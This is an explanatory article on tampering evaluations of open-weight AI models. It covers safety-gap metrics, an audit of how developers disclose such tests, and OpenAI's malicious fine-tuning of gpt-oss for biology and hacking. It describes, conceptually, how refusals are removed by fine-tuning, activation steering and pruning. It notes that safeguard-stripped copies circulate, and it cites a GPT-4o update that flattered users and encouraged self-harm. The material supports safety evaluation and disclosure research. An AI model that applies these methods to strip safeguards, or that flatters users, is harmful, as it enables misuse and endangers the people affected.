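# Disclosure of fine-tuning, steering and pruning evaluations in open-weight model releases

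## Open weights and tests on altered models

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that a model acquires in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. People often call such releases "open source", but most leave out the training data and the code that produced the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. A tampering evaluation tests a model after someone has deliberately altered it. It helps show what someone determined to misuse the model could do with it, which tests of the original file do not show. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists testing for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining, among its priorities. However, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional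 Evaluation Approaches* that few developers publish evaluations suited to open weights.

### What a download changes

Most people use AI models that run on a company's computers, through a website or a programming interface (an API). Every exchange passes through the company, so it can refuse customers, screen questions and answers, keep records or replace the model at any time. Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it on hardware they choose, without the developer's involvement. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, name five properties that follow from this: wider access, more freedom to customise, the ability to run the model locally, no way to withdraw it and little ability to monitor its use. These properties create risks, but they also let a hospital keep patient records on its own premises and let outside researchers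 study the model's internals.

Filters are the first protection an open-weight model loses. A filter is a separate program that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks what looks harmful. A developer can publish one alongside the weights, but the user can leave it switched off. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls this step trivial. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* still recommends filters against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and as a component for companies that build products on the model.

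Developers can't monitor how people use an open-weight model because they receive no record of what people ask it. Firms that host open models for paying customers are a partial exception, since they know which models they are running. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with these firms.

Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, which Casper and colleagues illustrate with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosts, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluation found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Taking down the download page would slow the spread, but existing copies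 would still work.

The only remaining safeguards are those the developer built into the weights, usually through refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, points out that users can also get round the safeguards of closed models with clever prompts ("jailbreaks") or by fine-tuning the models through an API. But the company hosting the model can still close the user's account or fix the fault.

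### Fine-tuning, steering and pruning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts so that it drafts in the house style. Fine-tuning on examples of compliance with harmful requests can teach a model to stop refusing them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), software from the research organisation FAR.AI for testing models with and without their safeguards, includes 51 such examples. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken refusals as a side effect.

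Steering changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text, but not its weights. In several models, researchers have found a pattern in the activations that accompanies refusal. Subtracting that pattern while the model runs makes it answer requests it would otherwise decline. The toolkit of Dombrowski and colleagues can also write this change permanently into the weights, so the line between steering and changing weights is not sharp.

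Pruning deletes weights or sets them to zero. People mostly do it to save money, since removing the weights that contribute least lets the model run on cheaper hardware. If some of the removed weights supported the model's refusals, the pruned model refuses less. Casper and colleagues note that other changes can also impair safety, including quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) and merging models, but that research on tamper resistance has concentrated on fine-tuning.

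An attacker may use any of these methods to stop a model from refusing, or to make it better at a dangerous task than it was at release. Removing refusals may be enough, since refusal training usually leaves the dangerous knowledge in place. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) treat the two aims separately in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of gpt-oss. To remove refusals, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts, and refusals fell to nearly zero while general ability held up. To add capability, they trained it on biology and hacking tasks with tools. They also observe that innocent work, such as training a model for general science or ordinary computer security, can add dangerous capability as a by-product.

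### Four scores and three differences

Suppose that testers give the same dangerous-capability test, scored in the same way each time, to several models. Four results matter:

- S0 is the score of the model as released.
- S1 is its score after testers have removed its refusals.
- S2 is its score after further training in the dangerous field, with refusals also removed.
- B is the score of the best open model already available.

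Three subtractions then separate things that a single score would mix together:

- safety gap = S1 − S0
- training gain = S2 − S1
- marginal gain = S2 − B

Dombrowski and colleagues define the safety gap as the difference in a model's effective dangerous capability before and after its safeguards are removed. They would ideally measure this capability with realistic harmful requests and expert answers, but they know of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. Instead, they estimate it by multiplying the share of harmful requests that the model complies with by its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge.

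The table below applies that method to invented numbers.

| Score | Model tested | Requests complied with | Accuracy | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | As released | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| S1 | Refusals removed | 95% | 60% | 57% |
| S2 | Further training | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| B | Best open rival, refusals removed | 100% | 64% | 64% |

The released model scores 3%, which makes it look safe. Removing its refusals raises the score to 57%, a safety gap of 54 percentage points, and further training raises it to 76%, a training gain of 19 points. A rival already scored 64%, so the marginal gain is 12 points. A developer who had stopped after removing refusals would have concluded that the release added nothing, because 57% is below the rival's score.

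A small safety gap can mean that the safeguards are hard to remove or that the test never triggered them. Many tests of dangerous knowledge use questions that are harmless in themselves, which models rarely refuse. On such tests, S0 and S1 are close even if the refusal training is easy to remove. Wallace and colleagues saw substantial refusals on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, where the released gpt-oss scored zero because it would not answer. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap also widens with model size.

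The training gain, S2 − S1, does not show whether fine-tuning brought out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) tries to define this distinction mathematically. The distinction matters for risk because an attacker may be able to bring out an existing ability with an easier method, but must find the right training material to teach a new one.

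The marginal gain depends heavily on how testers treated the rival. If the same further training would have lifted the rival in the example from 64% to 78%, the marginal gain would drop from 12 points to minus 2. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fine-tune the other open models they compared with gpt-oss, and so underestimated those models' worst-case capabilities. That omission tends to make gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which is the safer error.

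Marginal gain is also narrower than marginal risk, which Kapoor and colleagues define as the added danger of misuse beyond closed models and existing technology such as web search. A model with a higher test score might not give an attacker anything that a search engine wouldn't. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, warn that small increases can add up across a series of releases even when each release looks acceptable by itself. Measuring marginal gain makes this accumulation easy to miss, because every release raises B for the next one.

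### Why the result is a lower bound

S1 and S2 are the best scores that testers managed to obtain, and testers can try only a finite number of attacks. Let T be the set of alterations they tried and A the set of all alterations open to an attacker. Since T is only a part of A,

highest score over T ≤ highest score over A.

Adding another attack to T can raise the left-hand side or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. A high score therefore shows that the capability is within reach. A low score shows that these testers did not reach it with these methods, which is a much weaker finding. (Random error blurs the inequality a little, because the best of many noisy runs may owe something to luck.)

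Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that nobody can search all possible inputs, so the worst behaviour an evaluator finds through prompts is only a lower bound on the worst there is. The same is true of alterations, because even a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in its learning rate, number of steps, training method and data. Casper and colleagues consider exhaustive testing computationally prohibitive. Tampering tests come closer to the worst case than tests with prompts alone, but they still give only a lower bound, so Tse and colleagues are mistaken when they write that simulated tampering provides "tighter upper bounds" on what an attacker could extract.

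In experiments by Che and colleagues, fine-tuning generally drew out more suppressed knowledge than the best prompts did, so its success gave a cautious estimate of the most that new prompts might draw out. The result does not set a similar limit on what a better fine-tuning attack could achieve.

Past defences against tampering suggest that the distance between T and A is often large. Research teams commonly report that their safeguards survive fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, when other teams attacked such safeguards, the best held for only several hundred training steps.

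A lower bound can still be informative if the testers are stronger than the attackers they expect. Che and colleagues propose stress-testing models much as engineers design buildings to bear several times their intended load. Wallace and colleagues came close to this by using OpenAI's most effective internal training methods and assuming an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing. Such a result is a reasonable working estimate of the worst case at the time of release, but it will probably become outdated because the weights stay in circulation while training methods improve.

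### Eight questions for any report

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim is only a claim about a testing configuration unless it comes with an explanation of how the testers elicited the capability. For a test on an altered model, readers can reconstruct most of that configuration from the answers to eight questions.

1. Which alterations did the testers make? Safeguards that withstand one kind of tampering can fail against another, so a fine-tuning result leaves steering and pruning open.

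2. For which aim? Testers who only removed refusals have measured S1, and their report contains no information about S2.

3. With what attacker budget? Money is one part of it, and skill, computing time and data are others. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users with ready-made bypass tools, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the developer's own. The weaker groups benefit from the work of the stronger ones: once a professional team has stripped a model's safeguards and republished it, an ordinary user only has to download the result.

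4. How widely did they search for the best settings? Dombrowski and colleagues built automatic tuning into their toolkit because small changes in settings had defeated safeguards that were supposed to resist tampering.

5. With which tools? Web access can supply what the weights lack. Casper and colleagues describe a model with no knowledge of biological threats that still answered questions about them effectively once it had a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer.

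6. Against which baselines? Other open models give B, while closed models and human experts show how the result compares with the best ability available anywhere. It is worth checking whether the testers altered the rival models too.

7. Who checked the work? Developers can be tempted to build superficial safeguards that do well on a familiar test. The UK AI Security Institute ranks audits with full access to the weights among the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risk. Before release only the developer can grant that access, and an audit that comes afterwards cannot stop anything.

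8. What result would have stopped the release? OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in biology is meaningful help to novices in creating known biological threats, and Tse and colleagues would suspend any release that crosses a red line fixed for its field. Such wording still has to become a score on a particular test. If nobody chose that score in advance, a developer can reconcile almost any S2 with a decision to publish.

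## Which developers report tests on altered models

Until late 2025, OpenAI appears to have been the only developer of a leading open-weight model to publish tests on a deliberately altered version. The evidence is an audit by Casper and colleagues of the documents that developers released with sixteen widely used models. Thinking Machines has since published a fine-tuning study of its model Inkling. The audit predates the other large releases of 2026, including Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December.

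### An audit of sixteen models

Casper and colleagues chose ten families of language models by popularity. They ranked organisations by their models' all-time downloads on Hugging Face as of 15 October 2025, kept the top ten that had released a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others can adapt) during 2025, and took the most-downloaded model from each. They treated several sizes of a model as one entry when the developer documented them together, as Alibaba did with Qwen3.

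This method favours widely used models over the most capable ones. It also limits each organisation to one place, so it includes LLaDA-8B, a small model from an academic group, alongside Google's Gemma 3, but no models from Meta, Mistral or Moonshot AI.

The image and video models in the audit were selected because two earlier studies had highlighted them as common tools for making deepfakes, rather than for their general popularity. The text of the audit lists five (Stable Diffusion 1.x, FLUX, Wan 2.x, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video), and the results table adds a sixth, Stable Video Diffusion.

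Casper and colleagues checked each model for five kinds of safeguard: keeping harmful material out of the training data, training the model to resist tampering, testing it against tampering, releasing it in stages, and providing ways to trace its origin and later changes. They used a four-step scale to grade how much the developer had written about each one: no mention, one to three sentences, a paragraph, or a dedicated section or paper.

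The developers of the ten language families wrote about only two of the five safeguards, and the table gives their grades for those.

| Model family | Developer | Safety-minded data curation | Tampering evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No mention | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | Paragraph | Dedicated paper |
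| Nemotron Nano | NVIDIA | Paragraph | No mention |
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | Dedicated section | No mention |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | Paragraph | No mention |
| EXAONE Deep | LG AI Research | No mention | No mention |
| LLaDA-8B | GSAI-ML | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | No mention | No mention |

OpenAI's grade for tampering evaluations is based on its separate paper about fine-tuning gpt-oss. None of the other nine developers mentioned tests on altered models, and four of them mentioned none of the five safeguards. The makers of the image and video models wrote even less. Only Black Forest Labs (for FLUX) and Alibaba (for Wan) mentioned any safeguard, each with one to three sentences on data curation. Across all sixteen models and five safeguards, 71 of the 80 grades were "no mention".

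Data curation was reported most often, for six of the ten language model families, but the grades are slightly generous. Casper and colleagues point out that some of the passages describe safety training at a later stage, whereas filtering the original training data may matter more for resisting tampering. Readers also need a tampering test to tell whether the curation worked, because a model that never learned something and one that refuses to discuss it can look alike until someone removes the refusals. Of the six developers, only OpenAI reported both data curation and a tampering test, and one form of its data filtering turned out to be ineffective.

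### What the grades leave out

The scale measures the amount of text, regardless of quality. A long section about a weak test could earn the top grade and outscore a single precise sentence about a demanding one. Casper and colleagues say that they did not intend the table as a scorecard and that "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing.

The study also leaves out companion filters, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian, because a user can run the model without them. This fits its focus on safeguards that survive a download, but it means that a row of blanks does not show that a developer is indifferent to safety.

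Some of the documents are too old for the omission of these tests to mean much. The audit relies on a 2021 paper for Stable Diffusion and a 2023 paper for Stable Video Diffusion, but most of the work it cites on tampering evaluations, including the two public toolkits for running them, dates from 2024 and 2025. A developer writing in 2021 had no such practice to follow. DeepSeek, Google and Z.ai released their models in 2025, after researchers had repeatedly shown that fine-tuning could remove a model's safeguards, so an omission from their documents means more.

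### Three explanations for the silence

Casper and colleagues suggest that developers may not use these safeguards widely, may use them without documenting it, or may lack methods that work. They do not choose between these explanations, and each fits some of the safeguards better than others.

The blanks for tamper-resistant training and for tracing a model's origin are largely due to a lack of reliable methods, which leaves developers with little to report. Defences against fine-tuning have performed poorly when outsiders attacked them. Watermarks, which mark a model so that people can recognise it later, can become undetectable after fine-tuning, merging or pruning. Working out which models on Hugging Face descend from which others would take millions of pairwise comparisons with current techniques.

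Tampering evaluations require no new science. Developers fine-tune models every day, and they can remove a model's refusals and rerun the usual tests. Casper and colleagues note that even attacks lasting thousands of training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Attacking a model with a trillion parameters would cost more, but still little compared with building it.

Developers lack an agreed procedure. The two toolkits cover a range of attacks but do not specify how hard testers should try to bring out a capability or how widely they should search for the best settings. Testers also have no common unit for the size of an attack, which they can measure in training steps, tokens (the chunks of text a model processes), computing power or human effort. A developer that wants to test properly has to design its own test, and readers will struggle to compare the result with anyone else's.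 These difficulties justify publishing rough and inconsistent tests, but not publishing none at all.

The remaining possibilities are that developers did not run the tests, or ran them and did not report the results. Casper and colleagues say that private companies have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for open-weight models, and that the status quo may do little to encourage openness about risk management. A developer pays for the test, and a bad result gives it a reason to delay the release, while customers mostly compare prices and coding scores. The same incentives would tempt a developer that already had a bad result to leave it out of the model card.

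A more defensible reason for not reporting a test is that the details of a successful attack could help someone repeat it. This justifies withholding the training data and settings, but a developer can still disclose that it ran the test, which kinds of alteration it tried, and an overall score.

For most of the ten families, probably nobody ran a serious test on altered versions, since a developer with a reassuring result would have had good reason to publish it. Some developers may have run tests and not published alarming results, but the public documents don't show how many. Developers could resolve much of this uncertainty by adding a sentence to each model card saying whether they tested altered versions.

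### Missed uplift and superficial safeguards

Casper and colleagues warn that without common tampering evaluations, developers may miss a model's potential to increase people's ability to cause harm. They cite research in which training a model on a handful of examples, or letting it reason for longer, raised its capabilities well above those its developer had advertised. They call these untapped capabilities "capability overhangs" and say that researchers understand them poorly in open-weight models.

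The developers of the six image and video models in the audit reported no tests on altered versions. Yet according to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. Tests of the original models would not have covered these modified versions. Casper and colleagues also count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

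They also warn that developers may build superficial safeguards to do well on the tests that exist. Suppose two developers want a low score on a test of dangerous biology. One filters biology papers out of the training data, which takes effort, discards some harmless material and may leave the model with less useful knowledge. The other trains the finished model to decline biology questions, which is quick. If testers test the models only as released, both score close to zero, even though the second developer did much less work. If they first remove the refusals, the second model's score jumps, while the first model's may barely change. Without that second test, developers get no credit for the more durable method.

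A developer that knows which fine-tuning attack a tampering test will use could prepare its model for that attack alone. Published tests therefore need enough variety, or enough outside involvement, that developers can't train models just to pass them.

### Have developers become more open since?

The audit is more than a year old, and its models are well behind current releases. In Amazon's figures for Ergo (Amazon, 2026), the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9% and Ergo 74.2% on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, ahead of the closed models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at just over 71%. Open models remain far behind on other tests, such as Terminal-Bench Science, a set of scientific computing tasks on which Kimi scored 35.7% and Ergo 21.3%, against 67.9% for GPT-6 Astra. Because people can now download models that compete with the best closed ones at some kinds of work, their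 developers' silence about altered versions matters more than it did in 2025.

Research on a related subject gives reason to doubt that documentation has improved along with the models. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) examined what developers disclose about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text. They scored 41 releases or groups of releases from 17 model families against 24 yes-or-no requirements, on matters such as where the data came from and how much computing power the developer used. The language model GPT-5.6 collected the evidence and proposed scores, and both authors then checked every entry.

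Across 24 pairs of successive releases, disclosure fell in 11, rose in six and stayed level in seven. DeepSeek scored 6 points out of 24 for three releases, then 5, 4 and 3. Microsoft's Phi rose from 5 to 9 before falling to 7 and then 3. Google's Gemma fell from 5 to 4. All three families also appear in the audit of safeguards. Developers can also stop disclosing some items without a change in the total score. The second and third versions of OLMo both scored 17, but the third disclosed three items that the second had not and omitted three that it had.

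These scores do not measure safety testing, and developers may have reasons to keep training data secret, such as copyright lawsuits, that do not apply to tampering evaluations. The study is useful here mainly as a caution about crediting old documents to new models. Islam and Zaman did so only when the developer explicitly said that the information still applied. The same rule should apply to safety tests. A test on an altered gpt-oss is evidence about gpt-oss, and a later OpenAI model would need its own test.

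### Inkling and GLM-5.3

Thinking Machines has gone further than most developers by publishing its fine-tuning study. According to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026), Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model released in July, is meant to be fine-tuned for particular fields, and Thinking Machines offers a service called Tinker for doing so. The company therefore had a particular reason to test altered versions, since many customers never intend to use the original.

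Hugging Face trained Inkling further with Tinker for the launch post. The post also links to compressed copies made by another company, Unsloth. These copies are 86% smaller than the original and store the weights at very low precision, which can impair safety. Several altered versions of the model were therefore available, or easy to make, from around the day of its release, and people could make them without any harmful purpose.

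Inkling's launch post contains benchmark results, code samples and hardware requirements but doesn't mention the safety tests. Someone who read only that post would wrongly record Inkling as untested. Launch posts are meant to help people run a model, so the lack of any mention of tampering is weak evidence that a developer didn't test for it.

Z.ai has also changed its approach since the audit, in which GLM-4.5 received "no mention" for all five safeguards. Its framework with Concordia AI includes simulated tampering in evaluation. The company also delayed the release of GLM-5.3, and outsiders then tested the model again.

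### Amazon Ergo

Ergo is the newest large American open-weight model. In the launch announcement, Amazon describes it as a "frontier open-weights model" for software engineering and for long tasks that it carries out by itself, and promotes the freedom to customise it. The benchmark table compares Ergo with seven open and five closed models on twelve tests, of which seven cover coding, two cover science and machine learning, and three cover professional work. All twelve measure how useful the model is, and none measures how often it refuses harmful requests or what it could do after someone had removed its safeguards.

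A launch announcement is written for customers, so this gap alone does not show that Amazon skipped such tests. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets out processes for identifying, assessing and managing severe risks, and acknowledges that these risks call for specialised evaluation methods. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave feedback on the draft. But the framework describes what Amazon plans to do across its models. Readers would need a report on Ergo to learn which tests Amazon ran on it, and whether it tested altered versions.

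Ergo scored 65.4% on a private set of software tasks from Amazon's businesses, against 55.3% for GPT-5.5 and 40.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, two closed models of the previous generation. Casper and colleagues describe offensive hacking and defensive security as closely intertwined abilities, although skill at ordinary programming is not the same as skill at hacking. For a strong coding model like Ergo, a test of hacking ability after fine-tuning would be among the most informative that a developer could publish.

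Amazon's licence lets users fine-tune, modify, share and sell the model but forbids them from deliberately circumventing its safeguards, according to Cornelißen's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) in the German publication KIberblick. Cornelißen reports that by 2 December, the day after the release, versions with the safeguards circumvented were already circulating on Hugging Face, though using them breaches the licence.

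He gives no details of how the makers of these copies altered the model or how well the copies work, so they do not establish what a stripped-down Ergo can do. They do show that neither the licence nor the model's size prevented the attempt. According to Cornelißen, the smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four or eight of the latest data-centre graphics processors, depending on the type. Most hobbyists do not have such hardware, but they can rent it.

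A rule against circumventing safeguards may also hinder people who want to test them. To measure a safety gap, an outside researcher must first remove the model's refusals, which on a plain reading is what Amazon prohibits. Cornelißen mentions no exception for safety research. Casper and colleagues complain more generally that some major open-weight developers do not consistently promise legal protection to researchers who test safeguards in good faith, and that some put legal or technical obstacles in their way. The licence is more likely to deter a university than a criminal. Unless Amazon permits outside tests or publishes its own, the public could know less about altered versions than the people misusing them do.

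### The 2026 releases so far

In the table below, "none found" applies only to the document in that row. "Not examined" leaves open whether the developer reported such tests.

| Model | Document | Date | Fine-tuning, steering or pruning tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Ergo | Benchmark results in Amazon's launch announcement | 1 December 2026 | None found |
| Amazon Ergo | Model card and full licence | December 2026 | Not examined |
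| Inkling | Hugging Face's launch post | 15 July 2026 | None found |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines' separate study | 2026 | Fine-tuning |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai's model card and technical report | 2026 | Not examined |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4, Mistral Large 4, Muse Spark Open, Nemotron 3 Ultra, the latest Gemma, Inkling 2 | Model cards and technical reports | – | Not examined |

According to the table, OpenAI is no longer the only developer to have published fine-tuning tests, but there are too few entries to show whether the practice has become common. This is a narrower conclusion than the 2025 audit supported.

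## OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 in two sizes, of about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. Wallace and colleagues published their study of the models' worst-case risks the same day. They had trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, a method they call malicious fine-tuning (MFT), and compared it with other open models and with o3, an earlier closed model from OpenAI. The training raised the model's biology scores but hardly changed its hacking scores. The altered model stayed below o3 on almost all of OpenAI's own tests, which contributed to the company's decision to publish the weights.

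OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, also covers AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Wallace and colleagues did not train gpt-oss specifically for this, because it was not close to the "High" threshold and they did not expect a modest amount of extra training to change that. They focused on the larger model, so they reported no results for altered versions of the smaller one, which runs on a machine with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory.

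### The attacker OpenAI assumed

The attacker in the study understands machine learning, has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning (RL), can collect specialist data on harmful subjects, and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. In RL, the model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. The attacker cannot build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but can do a lot of further training on a finished one.

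Wallace and colleagues assumed such a strong attacker because they wanted to estimate what the most sophisticated actors could do. OpenAI cannot withdraw the weights, so the estimate has to cover the most capable person who might ever download them. The team therefore used the same RL system that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. They point out that a novice probably could not have assembled some of the biology datasets, so the test assumes a more capable attacker than a novice working alone. However, an expert could do the training and pass the model on to novices.

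The assumed seven-figure budget is large even by a developer's standards. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model's training run took 2.1 million hours on NVIDIA H100 chips, which would cost about $4.2 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The attacker probably differs from OpenAI more in expertise, data and money for failed experiments than in the ability to pay for a single run. METR (2025), one of the study's outside reviewers, notes that the assumption excludes better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that does major retraining and then releases the new weights.

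### Training away the refusals

In the first stage, Wallace and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe prompts. With only mild tuning of the settings, this training reduced refusals to nearly 0% and preserved the model's scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. An attacker can therefore remove the refusals with little or no loss of ability.

In OpenAI's reported results, the released model had looked robust, avoiding unsafe answers at least 96.7% of the time in every category of the company's standard test and about 98% or more when testers added known jailbreaks. It did worse on a harder set of long conversations, where it avoided unsafe answers about non-violent crime 69.2% of the time.

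OpenAI did not use steering or pruning. This omission matters less for the worst case in biology than for the cost of an attack, because people mostly use those methods against safeguards, and the training had already removed nearly all the refusals. Wallace and colleagues wanted to find out how easily someone could apply such methods after the release, but a training run on OpenAI's internal system cannot show what an attacker with a small budget could do by subtracting a refusal pattern from the activations. OpenAI left estimates of the cost of fine-tuning for later work.

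OpenAI published only a general description of the procedure and did not release the fine-tuned weights. This gives attackers less help, but it also prevents outsiders from rerunning the tests on the same model.

### Biology training with web browsing

For the biology version, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to alternate between reasoning, searching the web and reading what it found. Earlier work at the company had shown that browsing substantially raises scores on biological risk tests. The training data included public and internal biology datasets, browsing tasks from OpenAI's Deep Research product, and the material used to remove refusals. Wallace and colleagues also had o3 plant mistakes in laboratory protocols (written procedures for experiments) and trained gpt-oss to find them, because in early experiments it had fallen furthest short of human experts at debugging protocols.

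They used four main tests:

- Biorisk Tacit Knowledge has multiple-choice questions about know-how that is obscure outside a specialist field.
- Gryphon Free Response asks for long written answers about creating a biological threat.
- ProtocolQA asks the model to find and correct errors in published protocols.
- TroubleshootingBench does the same with procedures that scientists wrote down from their own laboratory work and that are not available online.

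Only Gryphon Free Response provoked substantial refusals.

The table below gives the percentage scores from Wallace and colleagues' paper, in the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The three rival open models were tested without browsing or malicious fine-tuning.

| Model | Tacit Knowledge | Gryphon Free Response | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss as released | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
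| gpt-oss, refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| The same, plus browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| The same, plus browsing and extra biology data | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| OpenAI o3, refusals removed, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |

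Removing refusals accounts for most of the rise on Gryphon Free Response, from 0 to 62.5%, but none of the rise on Tacit Knowledge or ProtocolQA, where it lowered the score slightly.

Browsing added 8.4 points on Tacit Knowledge, 4.4 on Gryphon Free Response, 3.1 on ProtocolQA and 0.9 on TroubleshootingBench. This order is plausible because a search engine can find an obscure fact more easily than the fault in an unpublished procedure. The extra biology data added between 0.3 and 4.6 points. Together, browsing and the extra data raised scores 2.0 to 9.0 points above those of the model fine-tuned only to stop refusing requests.

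Wallace and colleagues had the model answer each Tacit Knowledge question many times independently and took the most common answer, a method they call consensus@k, where k is the number of attempts. This did not improve the scores. Voting can correct occasional errors, but not when the model usually makes the same mistake.

The comparison with human experts depends on the test. On Gryphon Free Response, experts scored about 20%, far below the altered model. On Tacit Knowledge the most common expert answers were right 80% of the time, a little more often than the model's. The model fell well short of the expert baselines of 54% on ProtocolQA and 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench. (Wallace and colleagues describe the 54% as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, whereas OpenAI calls it a consensus baseline in the model card and gives a median expert score of 42%. The altered model is below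 both.)

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, provided four more tests, which cover virology troubleshooting, knowledge about particular human pathogens, molecular biology methods, and questions that few specialists in the world could answer. DeepSeek R1-0528 was the only rival open model in this comparison because SecureBio finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out. Wallace and colleagues also included Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to see how browsing would affect R1's performance.

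| Model | Virology | Human pathogens | Molecular biology | World-class biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, refusals removed | 42.2 | 48.7 | 47.9 | 42.0 |
| The same, plus browsing | 38.2 | 54.2 | 48.5 | 49.6 |
| The same, plus browsing and extra biology data | 36.4 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 47.9 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 43.0 | 26.7 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 44.8 | 50.6 | 44.3 | 43.1 |
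| OpenAI o3, refusals removed, with browsing | – | 49.0 | 47.5 | 54.8 |

The most heavily trained version of gpt-oss has the lowest score of the three on the virology test. The test has only 101 questions, so a six-point difference could easily be chance, but further training can also make a model worse at some things. An attacker can keep whichever version works best, so the worst-case estimate for each test should be the highest score any version reached, which is 42.2% in virology and 54.2% on human pathogens.

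### What filtering the training data achieved

OpenAI had already tried to limit what gpt-oss learned about dangerous biology. It reused GPT-4o's filters for harmful chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, and used several biology datasets about half as much as it otherwise would have.

To test the second measure, halving the biology data, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that does about equally well on general tests and whose developers had not reduced its biology data in this way. They removed the refusals from both models with the same training mixture. If the reduction had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse than o4-mini in biology. It did about as well as its general ability would predict, so the reduction had no substantial effect.

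This comparison is rough because the two models differ in other ways, any of which could have hidden a small effect. Halving is also a mild measure, because a model can still learn a fact that it sees half as often. The comparison covers only this reduction, so it doesn't show what the GPT-4o filters achieved. Other researchers have had much stronger results from removing dual-use biology text altogether.

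Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was also sceptical. In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model*, he writes that he would have hoped that filtering would sharply lower the virology scores, but sees no sign that it did. He guessed that the filtering did very little, though he gave a 40% chance that it had a big effect. A reply to his post points out that firm conclusions are difficult because OpenAI did not disclose how much data it removed or how sophisticated the filters were.

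Wallace and colleagues infer from their comparison that attackers may not quickly gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology text. But they also list this among the study's limitations, and say that restoring the documents that the filters removed might raise the scores further. Both statements could be true if the halved datasets contained mostly ordinary biology and the removed documents contained the material that matters. OpenAI could have tested this by training gpt-oss on the removed documents, but the study did not include that experiment.

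### Training on hacking challenges

For the cybersecurity version, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or decodes a message to find hidden text, the flag. The model worked in an isolated computing environment with a command line, standard security tools and a web browser. Wallace and colleagues used 264 challenges for training, a public set called Cybench to decide when to stop training, and a separate professional-level set for the final test. They blocked websites that contained solutions and saw no cases of the model using the browser to cheat.

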